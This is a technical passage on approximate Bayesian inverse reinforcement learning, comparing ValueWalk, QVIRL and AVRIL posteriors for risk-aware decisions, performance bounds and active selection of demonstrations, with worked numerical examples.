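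A simpler approach is to subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from each reward and then plan as usual. Bajgar and colleagues did this in the QVIRL paper's small grid, which has one square of unknown reward. From the bottom right corner, the agent can go up through the unknown square or left around it. Using mean rewards, going up has a Q-value of 8.0 and going left has 5.2. After subtracting two standard deviations, the Q-value of going up drops to 2.7 and the agent goes left. If QVIRL's standard deviation had been less than about half its actual size, the agent would have gone up through the unknown square.

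With one unknown reward, this subtraction gives the right standard deviation for the return. Along a route with several unknown rewards, it adds their standard deviations, which is correct only if the rewards are perfectly correlated. For nine independent rewards with standard deviation 1 and no discounting, it subtracts 18 from the return, when the correct amount is 6.

Even with an exact posterior, CVaR of return can be a poor guide if some of the uncertainty affects all policies equally. Suppose a safe policy's return is known except for a constant with standard deviation 10, and a risky policy's return includes the same constant plus an independent term with standard deviation 2. The returns then have standard deviations of 10 and 10.2, so CVaR penalises the risky policy by only 0.35 more than the safe one. Without the shared constant, the extra penalty would be 3.5. In an endless task,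 the demonstrations contain no information about this constant, so the prior largely determines how cautious the user's choice will be. The constant cancels if CVaR is applied to each policy's return minus the return of a default policy.

### Decisions with two correlated rewards

An independent fit can change a decision, as in the earlier example of two rewards, each with variance 1, and correlation 0.95. Suppose a path collects both rewards without discounting, for a mean total of 1.5, and the alternative is a safe return of 0.

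| | Standard deviation of the path's return | Expected return | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1.97 | 1.5 | −1.97 |
| Independent fit | 0.44 | 1.5 | 0.73 |

A user who maximises expected return takes the path in either case. A user who maximises CVaR should take the safe option, but the path looks better under the independent fit. Choosing the path lowers CVaR by 1.97 units under the exact posterior.

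The independent fit overstates the uncertainty about the difference between the two rewards, giving it a standard deviation of 0.44 instead of 0.32. Suppose a new route replaces one of the rewards with the other, for an average gain of 0.65, and the user will switch from the existing route only if the CVaR of the gain is positive. The CVaR is 0.09 under the exact posterior and −0.12 under the independent fit, so a user who relies on the fit would reject a worthwhile change.

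A narrow reward distribution can therefore make a user too bold in one decision and too cautious in another. Multiplying all the fitted standard deviations by the same factor would not fix both errors, because the distribution of the sum should be wider and that of the difference narrower.

### Returns on the 100 gridworlds

On their 100 random gridworlds, Bajgar and colleagues used each method's posterior to compute two policies, one maximising expected return and one maximising CVaR. They evaluated both under the true reward and under ValueWalk's samples. Returns are scaled within each grid so that, under the true reward, a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy 100. The figures after ± are standard errors.

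| Policy | Return under the true reward | Expected return under ValueWalk's posterior | CVaR under ValueWalk's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 ± 1.8 | 112.1 ± 2.8 | 59.9 ± 2.8 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 ± 1.3 | 107.7 ± 3.0 | 62.1 ± 2.3 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 ± 2.1 | 106.4 ± 3.2 | 49.0 ± 3.9 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 ± 1.9 | 89.6 ± 3.3 | 49.7 ± 2.8 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 ± 4.8 | 5.4 ± 2.7 | −86.3 ± 3.4 |
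| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 ± 1.1 | 27.1 ± 1.4 | 14.0 ± 1.3 |
| Optimal for the true reward | 100 | 64.0 ± 3.4 | −4.1 ± 4.5 |
| Random | 0 | 5.4 ± 1.4 | −17.1 ± 1.3 |

Comparisons within a column are safer than comparisons across columns. ValueWalk's mean policy has an expected return of 112.1 under its own posterior but only 75.4 under the true reward. Part of the difference is probably model error, because the prior ignores the link between high rewards and terminal squares. It gives non-terminal squares an average reward of −1 when their true average is about −1.6, so the learner overestimates the return from staying in them. Scaling by each grid's true returns may also contribute.

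Decision regret for expected return, the gap from ValueWalk's mean policy in the middle column, is 5.7 points for QVIRL and 106.7 for AVRIL. Decision regret for CVaR, the gap from ValueWalk's CVaR policy in the last column, is 12.4 for QVIRL and 48.1 for AVRIL.

Optimising CVaR gains little even with the reference posterior. ValueWalk's CVaR policy does only 2.2 points better in the worst cases than its mean policy, and its expected return is 4.4 points lower. This is plausibly because the prior mean is negative, so an agent maximising expected return already has reason to avoid unfamiliar squares. A prior with a mean of zero or above would make those squares more attractive and better test the value of caution.

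AVRIL's mean policy does worse than acting at random. The policy that maximises expected return depends only on the mean rewards, so AVRIL's narrow spread can't be the cause. Its mean rewards must be wrong in ways that change the policy. For example, if a square's estimated mean reward is 0.1 but its true reward is −1.6, the agent may stay there indefinitely and lose up to 16 units of return, whereas random moves would soon reach a terminal square.

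AVRIL's CVaR policy does much better, even though AVRIL's standard deviations are unreliable. Caution may help by discouraging the agent from lingering in squares that AVRIL still treats as uncertain. Ending the episode quickly also tends to increase the return in these grids, because about half of the terminal squares were made terminal for having the highest rewards. A policy computed from the prior alone would test this explanation. Because the prior mean reward is −1 everywhere, that policy would head for the nearest terminal square, and comparing its return with the other scores would show how much the demonstrations contributed to them.

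Total variation between predicted policies barely reflects AVRIL's poor returns. AVRIL's distance from ValueWalk's predicted policy is only about 0.04 greater than QVIRL's, but its mean policy earns 93 points less under the true reward. Averaged over 64 squares, a difference of 0.04 is equivalent to completely different predictions in fewer than three squares, but a few wrong actions can trap an agent in a bad part of the grid.

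The table only partly supports Bajgar and colleagues' summary that optimising CVaR improves the worst cases "at the cost of lower mean return for all methods". AVRIL's CVaR policy has a higher return than its mean policy on both measures. For ValueWalk, expected return under the posterior falls, but return under the true reward is essentially unchanged. For QVIRL, the worst cases improve by only 0.7 points, far less than the standard error.

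They also describe QVIRL's policies as only slightly worse than ValueWalk's. That is fair for the mean policy, which scores 4.6 points lower under the true reward, a gap that could be partly noise. But the CVaR policy scores 8.9 points lower under the true reward, and its expected return under the posterior is 18.1 points lower.

QVIRL loses 16.8 points of expected return for a 0.7-point gain in CVaR, which suggests that it misidentifies which routes are risky. Bajgar and colleagues attribute the lag in CVaR to less accurate tails. But QVIRL's mean policy already trails ValueWalk's by 10.9 points on CVaR, so errors in the mean probably contribute. To separate the two causes, one could shift all the existing ValueWalk samples by the same amount so that their average matches QVIRL's mean, which would keep the exact spread, skew and correlations. If a CVaR policy computed from the shifted samples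 did much better than QVIRL's, the shape of QVIRL's distribution would be causing the lag.

### High-confidence performance bounds

A user may already have a policy and want to know how bad it could be. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compute an upper bound on the policy's loss, meaning how much return it gives up compared with the optimal policy for the expert's unknown reward. Their method has three steps:

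1. Draw $N$ reward functions from the posterior with a version of PolicyWalk that fixes the overall scale of the reward.
2. For each one, find the optimal policy and compute the loss $Z_i=\max_{\pi'}J_{r_i}(\pi')-J_{r_i}(\pi)$.
3. Sort the losses and report the $k$th smallest, where $k$ is slightly above the desired percentile to allow for sampling noise.

The 95% confidence bound on the 95th percentile of loss is the $k$th smallest of $N$ sampled losses, where $k$ is $0.95N+1.645\sqrt{0.0475N}-0.5$, rounded up. Brown and Niekum's settings produce 495 samples, so the bound is the 478th smallest loss.

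The 95% confidence accounts only for the finite number of independent samples. Drawing more samples from an approximation that is too narrow gives a more precise estimate of the wrong percentile. Suppose a policy takes an exit whose reward has an exact posterior with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the alternative exit has reward 0. The 95th percentile of loss is 0.64. If the approximation halves the standard deviation, the percentile is 0, so the user concludes with high confidence that the policy loses nothing, even though it has a 16% chance of being the wrong choice under the exact posterior.

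In the extreme case, the posterior has collapsed to a single reward function. If the user evaluates the policy that is optimal for that reward, every sampled loss is zero, so the bound is also zero, even after a single uninformative demonstration.

A small ensemble can miss the upper tail of the loss distribution even if its members are independent draws from the exact posterior. The largest of $N$ independent losses exceeds the 95th percentile with probability $1-0.95^N$, which is only 23% for five members. Raising that probability to 95% takes 59 members.

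The bounds worked well with MCMC samples and good demonstrations in Brown and Niekum's tests on 200 random nine-by-nine grids. In one test, the bound on the 95th percentile was at least as large as the true loss 98% of the time. On average, it exceeded the true loss by 0.94 after one demonstration and by 0.13 after nine. An earlier theoretical bound exceeded the true loss by 143 after one demonstration and by 48 after nine, and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to match the new bound after one.

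Their experiment with imperfect demonstrations shows the effect of overconfidence. The expert took a random action 20% of the time, and Brown and Niekum varied the assumed rationality $c$, which plays the role of $\beta$. For values above 1 and up to 10, the bounds were accurate and tighter than a worst-case baseline. At 50, they were even tighter but often fell below the true loss. The cause was a wrong model of the expert, not an approximate posterior, though an approximation that is too narrow can make a bound fail in the same way. A user who doesn't know the true loss could easily mistake the tighter bound for a better one.

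Errors in the posterior's spread may affect the ranking of policies less than the bounds on their loss. In a driving simulation with one safe demonstration, Brown and Niekum's bounds were 0.85 for a careful driver, 1.09 for one that ignored other cars and 2.44 for one that tried to hit them. If a posterior that was too narrow had halved all three bounds, the ranking would still have been right, but a user with a fixed limit on acceptable loss might have approved a driver that the correct bound would have ruled out. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses such percentile bounds to judge whether a robot has seen enough demonstrations, so a posterior that is too narrow could end its training too early.

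### Fitting the approximation to the decision

If only some errors change the decision, an approximation could be designed mainly to avoid those. Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani (2011), in *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian*, propose measuring the gap between $p$ and $q$ by the extra loss expected under $p$ from choosing the action that is best under $q$ instead of the one that is best under $p$. When the loss is negative return, this is the decision regret used above.

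In one example, an operator must decide whether to shut down a nuclear power plant whose temperature is uncertain. The exact posterior has a large peak at a safe temperature and a small one near meltdown. A normal distribution that minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ covers only the large peak. One that minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ is wider but still gives too little probability to a meltdown, so both lead the operator to keep the plant running. A normal distribution fitted to give a good decision describes the posterior poorly but leads the operator to shut the plant down, which is the right choice.

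Lacoste-Julien and colleagues also found a regression problem in which the covariance of $q$ has no effect on the decision, because the best prediction under squared error depends only on the mean. How much an error in the mean matters depends on where the user needs predictions, much as the importance of an error in mean rewards depends on which states the policies visit.

Computing the regret requires the exact posterior, so the practical algorithm alternates between two steps. Given the current action, it chooses $q$ to minimise $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ plus $1/M$ times the action's expected loss under $q$, where $M$ is a constant. It then chooses the best action under the new $q$. When $M$ is very large, the loss term becomes negligible and the method becomes ordinary variational inference.

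Applying this simplified algorithm directly to rewards could cause a new error. Suppose the exact posterior is normal with mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the approximating family includes it, and the loss is negative return. Setting the derivative with respect to the mean of $q$ to zero gives

$$m_q=m+\frac{\Sigma\,d_\pi}{M}.$$

The fit is no longer exact. It raises the expected return of the current policy by that return's variance divided by $M$, so policies with the most uncertain returns get the largest bonus. In the two-reward example the variance is 3.9, so with $M=10$ the bonus is 0.39. If the path's true expected return were −0.2, the safe option would be better, but an algorithm that started with the path would estimate the path's return at 0.19 and keep it, while one that started with the safe option would correctly stay there. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues warn that the simplified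 version doesn't reliably improve a bound on the true objective when $M$ is moderate. Their derivation also requires a loss with an upper limit, which normally distributed rewards don't provide.

In their experiments on classification, adjusting a poor approximation to the decision helped only slightly, and far less than using a better approximation of the whole posterior. They scored each method from 0 for the best possible decisions to 1 for the worst. When the losses for the two kinds of mistake were moderately unequal and the test data resembled the training data, their algorithm reduced the score of a Laplace approximation from 0.0099 to 0.0084. Expectation propagation, a general method that ignores the loss, scored 0.0011. With the most unequal losses, the Laplace approximation scored 0.1891, their algorithm 0.1890 and expectation propagation 0.0033.

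*Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities* (2019) extends the idea to decisions with continuous outcomes. It treats the adjustment as fine-tuning, so $q$ still describes the posterior almost as well as a standard fit does. *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (2022) combines the idea with expectation propagation, as the 2011 results had suggested.

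For reward learning, the main drawback is that the user must specify the decision before fitting the posterior. Changing the environment, the discount rate or the degree of caution changes which errors matter and may require another fit. The algorithm would also need to find a new policy at every round, which would bring back some of the planning that AVRIL and QVIRL avoid. *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks* (Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) instead corrects the predictions after inference, whichever approximation produced them. A similar correction for rewards would let a user keep one general posterior and adjust the predicted returns separately for each decision.

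## Which errors change the next demonstration requested

In active inverse reinforcement learning, the learner chooses the state where the expert's next demonstration starts. It computes a reward posterior from the demonstrations it has, scores every possible starting state, and requests a trajectory from the highest-scoring one. It then updates the posterior with the new trajectory and repeats until its demonstration budget runs out. The scores depend on the posterior's spread, so a learner whose approximate posterior has the right mean rewards but the wrong spread can find a good policy and still request the wrong demonstrations.

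### Expected information gain

The expected information gain (EIG) is the average amount, in nats, by which a new demonstration would reduce the entropy of the reward posterior. For a trajectory $\tau$ starting in state $s_0$, it equals

$$\mathrm{EIG}(s_0)=\mathbb{E}_{r\sim p(r|\mathcal D)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau|r,s_0}\big[\log p(\tau|r,s_0)-\log p(\tau|s_0,\mathcal D)\big].$$

*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses posterior samples to estimate the expected information gain from a demonstration starting in $s_0$. For each sampled reward, the method simulates an expert's actions from $s_0$ and divides the probability of those actions under that reward by their average probability under all the samples. The estimate is the average log of this ratio. The method needs the optimal Q-values for every sampled reward, but it doesn't recompute the posterior for each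 hypothetical demonstration.

The ratio can't exceed the number of samples, because the average includes the reward that produced the trajectory. An ensemble of five therefore never gives an estimate above $\ln 5 = 1.61$ nats, and an ensemble whose members have all converged to the same reward gives zero for every state.

The formula is a difference between two entropies. The first measures how unpredictable the expert's actions are now, and the second measures how unpredictable they would be if the learner knew the reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains the formula this way for a related problem, in which a user picks from a small set of candidate reward functions.

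Leaving out the second entropy can stop learning. Bajgar and colleagues (2025) built a gridworld with a "jail" square that the agent can't leave, so all five actions there are equally good. The expert's choice there has the highest possible entropy, 1.61 nats, but it would have the same entropy if the reward were known, so the information gain is zero. A learner using a criterion from Kweon, Hwang and Park (2023), which includes only the first entropy, requested demonstrations from the jail every time. With EIG, the learner found an optimal policy within 10 queries in all 16 runs.

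QVIRL could have a milder version of this problem, because under its loss an even split of choices can't rule out a strong but unknown preference. Its estimate of information gain could therefore stay high after such a split, and it could keep requesting demonstrations at a square where almost nothing is left to learn.

Correlations between states also affect EIG. Suppose a trajectory passes through two squares with two actions each, and the same unknown reward determines the best action in both. If the expert is very reliable, the first choice provides up to 0.69 nats and the second adds nothing. An approximation that treats the two squares as independent would give an estimate of 1.39 nats, so the learner could request this trajectory over one that resolves two separate uncertainties.

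### Value at risk

Brown, Cui and Niekum proposed a different criterion in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019). For each starting state, the learner computes the percentile of policy loss used in the earlier performance bounds, typically the 95th. It then requests a demonstration from the state where this value at risk is greatest.

This criterion depends on the upper tail of the loss and is unaffected by uncertainty that can't make the current policy wrong. If the learner knows which action is best in a state but not by how much, EIG may still be high for a query there, while the value at risk is zero.

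Even an exact posterior can lead to a poor query under this criterion. Bajgar and colleagues give an example with two states. In the first state, one action has reward 2 and the other −2, and both lead to the second state. In the second, the rewards are 10 and −10, and both actions end the episode. The learner doesn't know which action is better in either state. With $\gamma=0.9$, the worst-case loss is 22 from the first state and 20 from the second, so the learner requests the expert's action in the first state. If the expert always picks the better action, this demonstration reduces the expected loss, averaged over the two starting states, from 10.5 to 9.5, whereas one in the second state would reduce it to 1.

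The paper's own criterion, PAC-EIG, measures the expected information gain (EIG) about whether the policy's action in each state is optimal, nearly optimal or clearly worse than an alternative. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning here that the policy's regret is below a limit $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

### Shrinkage and collapse

Some errors in spread don't affect the choice of query. Consider a request for a single action in a state with two options, and let the gap between their Q-values have a normal posterior with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. When $\sigma$ is small,

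$$\mathrm{EIG}\approx\tfrac12\,\beta^2\,p(1-p)\,\sigma^2,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the expert's action at the mean gap. Halving every standard deviation divides every gain by four, so the ranking stays the same. It also stays the same for a nearly perfect expert, because the gain then depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$. Halving all the standard deviations doubles this ratio in every state.

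Between these extremes, uniform shrinkage can change the ranking. The table shows three states with $\beta=1$. A positive gap favours the current policy's action.

| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | 1.5 | 8 | 3 |
| EIG, exact | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| EIG, standard deviations halved | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 95% value at risk, exact | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
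| 95% value at risk, standard deviations halved | 1.2 | 0 | 0.5 |

EIG selects C under either posterior, although A and B swap ranks below it. Value at risk selects C under the exact posterior and A under the narrower one. Value at risk is more sensitive here because the loss is positive only when the gap is negative, and the narrower posterior makes a negative gap in B or C much less likely. If a narrow posterior gives every state less than a 5% chance of a wrong action, the value at risk is zero everywhere and can't rank the states.

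Collapse distorts the choice of the next demonstration more when it affects only some states. If the standard deviation in C falls to 0.2 while A and B stay exact, the estimated gain in C drops from 0.29 to about 0.002 nats, and the most informative state becomes the least likely to be requested.

AVRIL's variance collapsed in this uneven way in the three-by-three test. A more basic limitation is that AVRIL learns only one Q-function, while most criteria require a distribution over Q-values or policies. With a single set of Q-values, the two terms in the EIG formula are always equal, so the gain is zero in every state. The policy that is optimal for those Q-values also has zero value at risk.

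In the QVIRL paper, Bajgar and colleagues worked around this by sampling rewards from AVRIL's posterior and running value iteration, a standard planning algorithm, on each sample. This gives a distribution over Q-values, but it requires known transition probabilities and reintroduces the planning that AVRIL was designed to avoid. Any error in the reward distribution also carries over to the Q-values.

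### Tests of active learning

Two earlier papers on active learning, one by Bajgar and colleagues and the other titled *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report trying Chan and van der Schaar's variational method and finding its uncertainty estimates unreliable for active learning, without giving measurements. Both used MCMC instead, with PolicyWalk for the gridworld with the jail and ValueWalk for grids with a separate random reward in each square.

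Sampling took most of the computing time. In the later paper, it took from 5 seconds per query on the smallest grid to about 5 minutes on a ten-by-ten grid, while scoring the states took negligible time. A faster way to compute the posterior would therefore make active learning much faster, provided that it led to requests for similar demonstrations.

In the QVIRL paper's tests on random gridworlds, each method started with one demonstration and could request up to 30 more, each at most five steps long, using expected information gain (EIG) about the reward. QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk. AVRIL did significantly worse and stopped improving after about 10 queries, even when value iteration converted its rewards to Q-values.

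Bajgar and colleagues conclude that AVRIL's uncertainty doesn't update enough to find informative queries. The variance formula derived earlier may explain why, because it doesn't depend directly on the number of demonstrations. An active learner using AVRIL can request the same state again if it still looks uncertain after a query, and may never request a state whose variance has collapsed. A record of the states requested would show whether either happened.

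Each method both chose its demonstrations and learned from them, so the test doesn't isolate the quality of the queries. AVRIL's mean policy was worse than random on similar grids when every method had the same demonstrations, so part of its deficit in this test probably comes from how it learns from demonstrations.

On Lunar Lander, where ValueWalk can't provide a reference, Bajgar and colleagues compared QVIRL only with random querying. QVIRL began with one expert trajectory and chose starting states from 100 candidates taken from expert data. Each query returned a 10-step segment. Over 10 runs, QVIRL substantially outperformed random querying with both EIG and value at risk.

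This shows that QVIRL's uncertainty is useful for choosing where to query, but random querying is an easy baseline to beat. Picking the candidate farthest from the states already demonstrated might also beat random querying, without any posterior. An ensemble of Q-functions would be a harder baseline, since its disagreement can be used in the same criteria. The candidates also came from the expert's trajectories, so the experiment provides little evidence about queries in situations the expert avoids.

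### When the posterior selects its own data

In active learning, an approximation error affects both the conclusions drawn from the demonstrations and which demonstration the learner requests next. If the posterior is too narrow in some state, the learner is less likely to request a demonstration there, so it may never see the evidence that would correct the error. A posterior that is too wide is less harmful because it leads to a query, and the resulting demonstration should narrow it, unless the width of the method's posterior doesn't respond to data.

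Exact inference doesn't have this problem. Its posterior remains correct even if a poor criterion chose the starting states, because each choice depends only on earlier demonstrations. The choice therefore adds no information about the reward and cancels from Bayes' rule.

Bajgar and colleagues proved that PAC-EIG with an exact posterior eventually meets its target, because the initial uncertainty is finite and, until a policy meets the target, some state always offers at least a minimum amount of information. The resulting bound on the number of queries is extremely loose. For a ten-by-ten grid with five actions, $\beta=4$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, it is about nine trillion single-action queries. In their experiment on such grids, a version of PAC-EIG that weights states by how often the policy visits them met the target within 50 queries.

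The guarantee doesn't hold for a collapsed posterior. The best policy under such a posterior has zero estimated regret, so the target would appear to be met before the learner made any queries.

### The Thompson sampling result

Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, analysed how such errors accumulate in a simpler setting, the bandit problem, where a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and receives a random reward whose mean is unknown. Thompson sampling draws a set of mean rewards from the posterior and picks the arm with the highest drawn mean. Regret is the total expected reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm. If regret is linear, the average loss per round never falls to zero.

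They measure inference error with the $\alpha$-divergence,

$$D_\alpha(p,q)=\frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\left(1-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\left(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)^{\alpha}\right]\right),$$

which approaches $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ as $\alpha$ goes to 0 and $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ as $\alpha$ goes to 1. They prove that keeping this error below a small constant in every round doesn't rule out linear regret, for two different reasons.

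For $\alpha>0$, the approximation can explore too much, because it can move a little probability to the worse arm in every round, however certain the exact posterior has become. Even with $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ held to 0.1, it can keep choosing the worse of two arms at least 9.5% of the time indefinitely.

For $\alpha<1$, the approximation can explore too little. Suppose the prior gives the worse arm a 90% chance of being better, and the approximation raises this to 100%. The learner then always chooses the worse arm. Phan and colleagues assume that this arm's rewards reveal nothing about the difference between the arms, so the exact posterior stays at 90%. The learner never finds the better arm, even though $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ stays at only 0.105.

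Their remedy applies when $\alpha\le0$, which includes the divergence that variational inference usually minimises. In round $t$, the learner picks an arm uniformly at random with a probability, such as $1/t$, that falls towards zero but has an infinite sum over all rounds. The learner therefore keeps collecting data on every arm, so the exact posterior $p$ concentrates on the best one. An approximation $q$ with bounded $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ must eventually concentrate there too, because the divergence would be large if $q$ gave substantial probability to an arm that has almost none under $p$. Under standard conditions on the prior and rewards, regret becomes sublinear even if the bound on the divergence is a large constant.

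In simulations with 50 arms, random exploration reduced the regret of both a variational approximation that ignored correlations and an ensemble of five models. To separate the effect of a bad posterior on the choice of arms from its effect on the data collected, Phan and colleagues had the approximations choose arms using data collected by exact sampling, and then did the reverse. The approximations did much better with this data. Exact sampling did about as badly as the approximations when it used the approximations' data, so most of the damage came from the data.

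The theorems don't apply directly to active inverse reinforcement learning. A bandit learner's losses add up with every bad choice, whereas active inverse reinforcement learning is judged by its final policy, and a wasted demonstration only uses up one query. The theorems also describe long-run behavior, and a budget of 30 queries is short. Demonstrations share information between states, since a trajectory passes through several squares and each Q-value depends on later rewards, so a state is less likely to receive no information at all. However, EIG always selects the highest score, while Thompson sampling sometimes tries an arm that looks worse, so EIG may be less likely to correct a badly underestimated gain.

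An easy way to adapt the remedy is to occasionally start a demonstration from a random state. If query $t$ is random with probability $1/t$, about 4 of 30 queries would be random. That is few for a grid of 64 squares, and random queries wouldn't help if AVRIL's variance didn't change with the new data. The theorem also requires a bounded divergence, but $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ grows without limit as a variance shrinks towards zero.

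The data-swapping experiment would transfer more directly. ValueWalk would run on the demonstrations that AVRIL requested, and AVRIL on those that ValueWalk requested. The results would show how much of AVRIL's stall comes from which demonstrations it requests and how much from what it learns from them.
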